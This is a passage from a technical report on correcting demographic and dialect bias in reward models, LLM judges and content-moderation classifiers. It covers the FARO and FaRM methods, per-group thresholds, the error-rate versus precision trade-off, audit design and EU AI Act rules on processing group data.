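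Choi and colleagues also argue that a fair reward always produces a chatbot at least as fair as an unconstrained reward would, apart from a small error. This fails when the unconstrained reward's bias offsets the chatbot's starting bias. Suppose a chatbot starts out writing in Standard American English 60% of the time and African American English the other 40%, and an unconstrained reward scores African American English 0.41 points higher. By the formula for reward training, with β set to 1, the chatbot ends up using each dialect half the time, while a neutral reward would leave it using Standard American English 60% of the time.

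FARO was tested on three models with roughly 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, using BBQ, a set of questions, some of which don't give enough information to answer. On those questions, the score for stereotyped answers fell from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma 2 with the best constraint, and from 11.4 to 10.9 for Qwen 2.5 with the worst. Accuracy never fell by more than 2 points. But the comparison was with the original language model, not with a reward model trained on the same data without the constraint, so some of the improvement may come from the training data.

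Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, correct a reward model after training. They first compared nine reward models with the preferences of about 1,500 people. Agreement was 3.5 to 8.4 percentage points higher for the best-matched ethnic group than for the worst-matched. Their method, FaRM, uses a language model's answers to controversial questions, written from different groups' perspectives, and trains the reward model to score these answers equally. A second term in the training objective limits how far the reward model's weights can move.

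| | Gemma 2B, before | Gemma 2B, after | Llama 3.2 3B, before | Llama 3.2 3B, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average gap in agreement | 5.9 points | 3.4 points | 5.5 points | 3.1 points |
| Mean squared score difference | 0.534 | 0.078 | 2.671 | 0.447 |
| Chat accuracy | 94.4% | 88.8% | 91.6% | 81.8% |
| Safety accuracy | 49.9% | 45.4% | 92.7% | 87.5% |

The fall in squared score differences is weak evidence that FaRM worked, because multiplying every score by 0.4 would reduce them by 84%, about as much as FaRM did, without changing any rankings. The smaller gap in agreement is better evidence because rescaling can't produce it. However, Li and colleagues tried several settings on the test data and reported the best one. They also found that agreement can fall slightly for groups the model already served well, so the gap may be smaller partly because the model got worse for those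 groups.

The drop in safety accuracy hurts everyone, including the groups the correction is meant to help. Without the limit on the weights, FaRM's ideal solution would give every answer the same score, which would be perfectly equal but useless for telling good answers from bad ones.

Another 2025 method by Ouyang and colleagues treats reward as a resource and balances the total against how evenly training distributes it. Li and colleagues say it focuses on general language modelling, not demographic fairness. Distributing reward evenly across answers doesn't necessarily distribute it evenly across groups of people.

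Avoiding stereotypes can also interfere with judging relevance. Among the 16 dedicated reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested, those that avoided stereotypes more strongly had a weaker preference for a relevant stereotypical sentence over an irrelevant one (rank correlation 0.63, *p* = 0.009). The correlation doesn't prove that avoidance weakened this preference. InternLM2-7B, for example, may simply be poor at recognising relevance, since it scored irrelevant sentences higher than relevant anti-stereotypical ones about 52% of the time.

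### Fine-tuning on community texts

Latimer is a version of GPT-4o mini that its developer fine-tuned on folk tales, oral histories and grassroots publications. Dorn and colleagues compared it with the ordinary GPT-4o mini on their labelled tweets. The ordinary model falsely detected anger 2.8 times as often in tweets with high dialect density as in the others, and Latimer did so 2.6 times as often. The ratio for false disgust fell from 2.9 to 2.3, and for missed joy from 4.0 to 3.5.

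All three changes are small improvements, but Dorn and colleagues don't test whether they could be due to chance. Average F1 also fell slightly, from 0.59 to 0.56. The texts, which included folk tales, may have been too far removed from the task of identifying angry tweets.

### Separate thresholds for each group

An operator can leave the scores unchanged and require a higher or lower score before flagging one group's messages. In the earlier invented example, the tool has a false positive rate of 2% and a miss rate of 10% for group A. If scores for harmful and harmless messages follow normal curves of equal width, the operator has the following options for group B.

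| Threshold for group B | False positive rate | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as before | 4% | 30% |
| Raised to match A's false positives | 2% | 41% |
| Lowered to match A's misses | 16% | 10% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms for group B but exposes its members to more abuse if the abuse comes from within the group. Both of group B's error rates can match group A's only if the tool becomes better for B or worse for A.

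Separate thresholds also require the operator to know each sender's group when making a decision. If the operator infers it from dialect, the dialect model's errors carry over into moderation. And two people who send the same message can get different decisions, which many people would consider unfair in itself.

### Why equal error rates and equal precision conflict

A tool with the same error rates for both groups, such as one that catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones in each, can't satisfy every definition of fairness if one group sends more harmful messages.

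| Out of 10,000 messages | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful messages | 1,000 | 200 |
| Harmful messages caught | 900 | 180 |
| False alarms | 180 | 196 |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 83% | 48% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag on a message from group B is much less likely to be correct than a flag on one from group A. To raise group B's precision to 83% and still catch 180 harmful messages, the tool could make only 36 false alarms, a false positive rate of 0.37%, which is less than a fifth of group A's. If it still made 196 false alarms, it would need 980 correct flags to reach 83%, but group B sent only 200 harmful messages.

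The general relationship is

false positive rate = detection rate × π/(1 − π) × (1 − *v*)/*v*,

where π is the share of messages that are harmful and *v* is the precision. If two groups have the same detection rate and precision but different values of π, their false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are degenerate cases, such as a perfect tool, which has no false positives in either group. Chouldechova published this argument in 2017. The same year, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan published a similar result for scores. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of harm in both groups, the average scores of harmful messages and of harmless messages can't both be equal across groups, unless the groups have equal shares of harm or prediction is perfect.

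An operator therefore has to choose between equal error rates and precision. Equal error rates seem more important for a filter that blocks messages automatically, because error rates determine how often harmless users lose a message and how often abuse gets through. Precision matters more for a tool that sends cases to a human investigator, who needs to know how much weight to give a flag.

An experiment by Choi and colleagues on US census data shows that a correction can improve one fairness measure without improving another. Adjusting a classifier's decisions after training narrowed the gap in positive predictions between groups from 3.7 to 2.6 points, and FARO narrowed it to 0.7. The gap on the measure they call equalised odds stayed at about 11 points with both methods.

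The conflict doesn't justify every disparity. Two versions of a message with the same meaning are either both harmful or both harmless, so it is mathematically possible for a tool to score them alike. If the groups appear to differ only because annotators mislabelled one group's messages, correcting the labels removes the conflict.

### The case that correction hides bias

The best-known evidence comes from a 2024 *Nature* paper by Hofmann and colleagues, which compared what language models associate with African Americans when a prompt states the race and when only the dialect suggests it. According to Haq and Saldías, models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4, described the named group in uniformly positive terms but still judged people who wrote in the dialect negatively. This gap was especially large in these newer models.

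Human raters can easily spot an insult to a named group. They are unlikely to notice that a model suggests a less prestigious job to a dialect speaker, because they would also have to see its answer to the same text in Standard American English. Feedback can therefore correct the insults without affecting the job suggestions. The difference between the two kinds of prejudice grows even if only the descriptions of the named group improve, so it doesn't show that feedback made dialect prejudice worse.

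Haq and Saldías describe a similar result from Bai and colleagues. GPT-4 showed little or no bias on standard tests such as BBQ, but it showed significant bias in every category covered by tests of implicit association, most strongly for race. BBQ is also one of the benchmarks on which FARO reduced bias, so that improvement could have left the response to dialect unchanged.

Newer models still treat the dialects differently. In 2026, Kondapally and colleagues found gaps in personality ratings using the same pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* checked whether sentiment labels changed with dialect in six models from 2024 and 2025. To exclude translation errors, the researchers kept only tweets that had the same label after translation into Standard American English and back, and whose back-translations native speakers had judged natural.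 Between 13% and 48% of these tweets still received a different label in Standard American English. This is a partial replication because sentiment labels aren't decisions about people.

A tool's errors in real decisions don't depend on how politely the model describes a group. An auditor can count how often a tool flags harmless messages from dialect speakers. If that number falls, those speakers are better off, whatever associations remain in the model. Some measures of this kind have improved. Obliviator greatly narrowed the gap in how well a classifier recognised men's and women's occupations, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant effect of names in five current models.

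This report has little evidence on corrections to judges and reward models. It has separate measurements of false positives and misses by dialect for only one of the methods above, fine-tuning on community texts, which changed both very little. Reducing bias related to names may also not reduce bias related to dialect.

### A test that can tell the difference

The test compares the corrected tool with the original. If the correction involved training, the test also needs to include a version trained on the same data without the correction, to separate the effect of the method from that of the data. The table gives invented results for three corrections that could each look successful on a narrow test. The gaps are between groups A and B.

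| Gap between groups | Before | Bias reduced | Bias hidden | B's threshold raised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score, when the text states a race | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Score, when only dialect differs | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| False positive rate | 2 points | 0.3 points | 2 points | 0 points |
| Miss rate | 20 points | 4 points | 20 points | 31 points |

An auditor who tested only stated race could not tell whether the bias had been reduced or hidden. An auditor who counted only false positives would prefer the raised threshold, even though it leaves group B with the most missed abuse.

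The test must use new text and a new measure. If developers trained a reward model to give two groups equal scores, equal scores on similar text are a poor test of whether it ranks their answers correctly. For dialect, speakers of the dialect should write the messages and their Standard American English versions, and other speakers should label them. The pairs should include constructions such as "ain't nobody", because *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that such grammar triggered the strongest preference for Standard American English in all six models. The test also needs the harmless-rewording baseline, varied quality and sample sizes described earlier.

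The last part of the test is to measure outcomes once the tool is in use. For a filter, reviewers from each group can label random samples of blocked and allowed messages. The operator should also track how much each group posts. If dialect speakers leave, or switch to Standard American English to avoid the filter, the measured false positive rate can fall even if the tool hasn't improved.

For a reward model, the developer can train one chatbot on the original scores and another on the corrected ones, then ask users from each demographic group to rate the replies without knowing which chatbot wrote them. For a judge that screens job applicants, the employer should have people independently assess some of the applicants the judge rejected. Otherwise the employer will learn only about mistakes among the applicants who passed.

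### Group data and the EU AI Act

Testing with matched pairs requires no personal information about users, because the tester controls the cue. Measuring error rates by group requires knowing which group each person belongs to. This information is best collected from people who volunteer it for an audit, since guesses from names or dialect add errors. FARO requires group labels during training, and applying separate thresholds requires them for every decision.

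European data protection law restricts the use of data that reveals ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. Gender, age and dialect are not on that list, but a record of someone's dialect may reveal their ethnic origin.

Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

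Tools that screen job applicants or grade students generally count as high-risk. Ordinary content moderation isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a platform that wants to audit a toxicity classifier or guard model needs another legal basis, such as users' explicit consent. The exception in the 2024 text also covers only providers, not companies that use someone else's system. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to those companies and to other AI systems, so an operator planning an audit has to check which version is in force.
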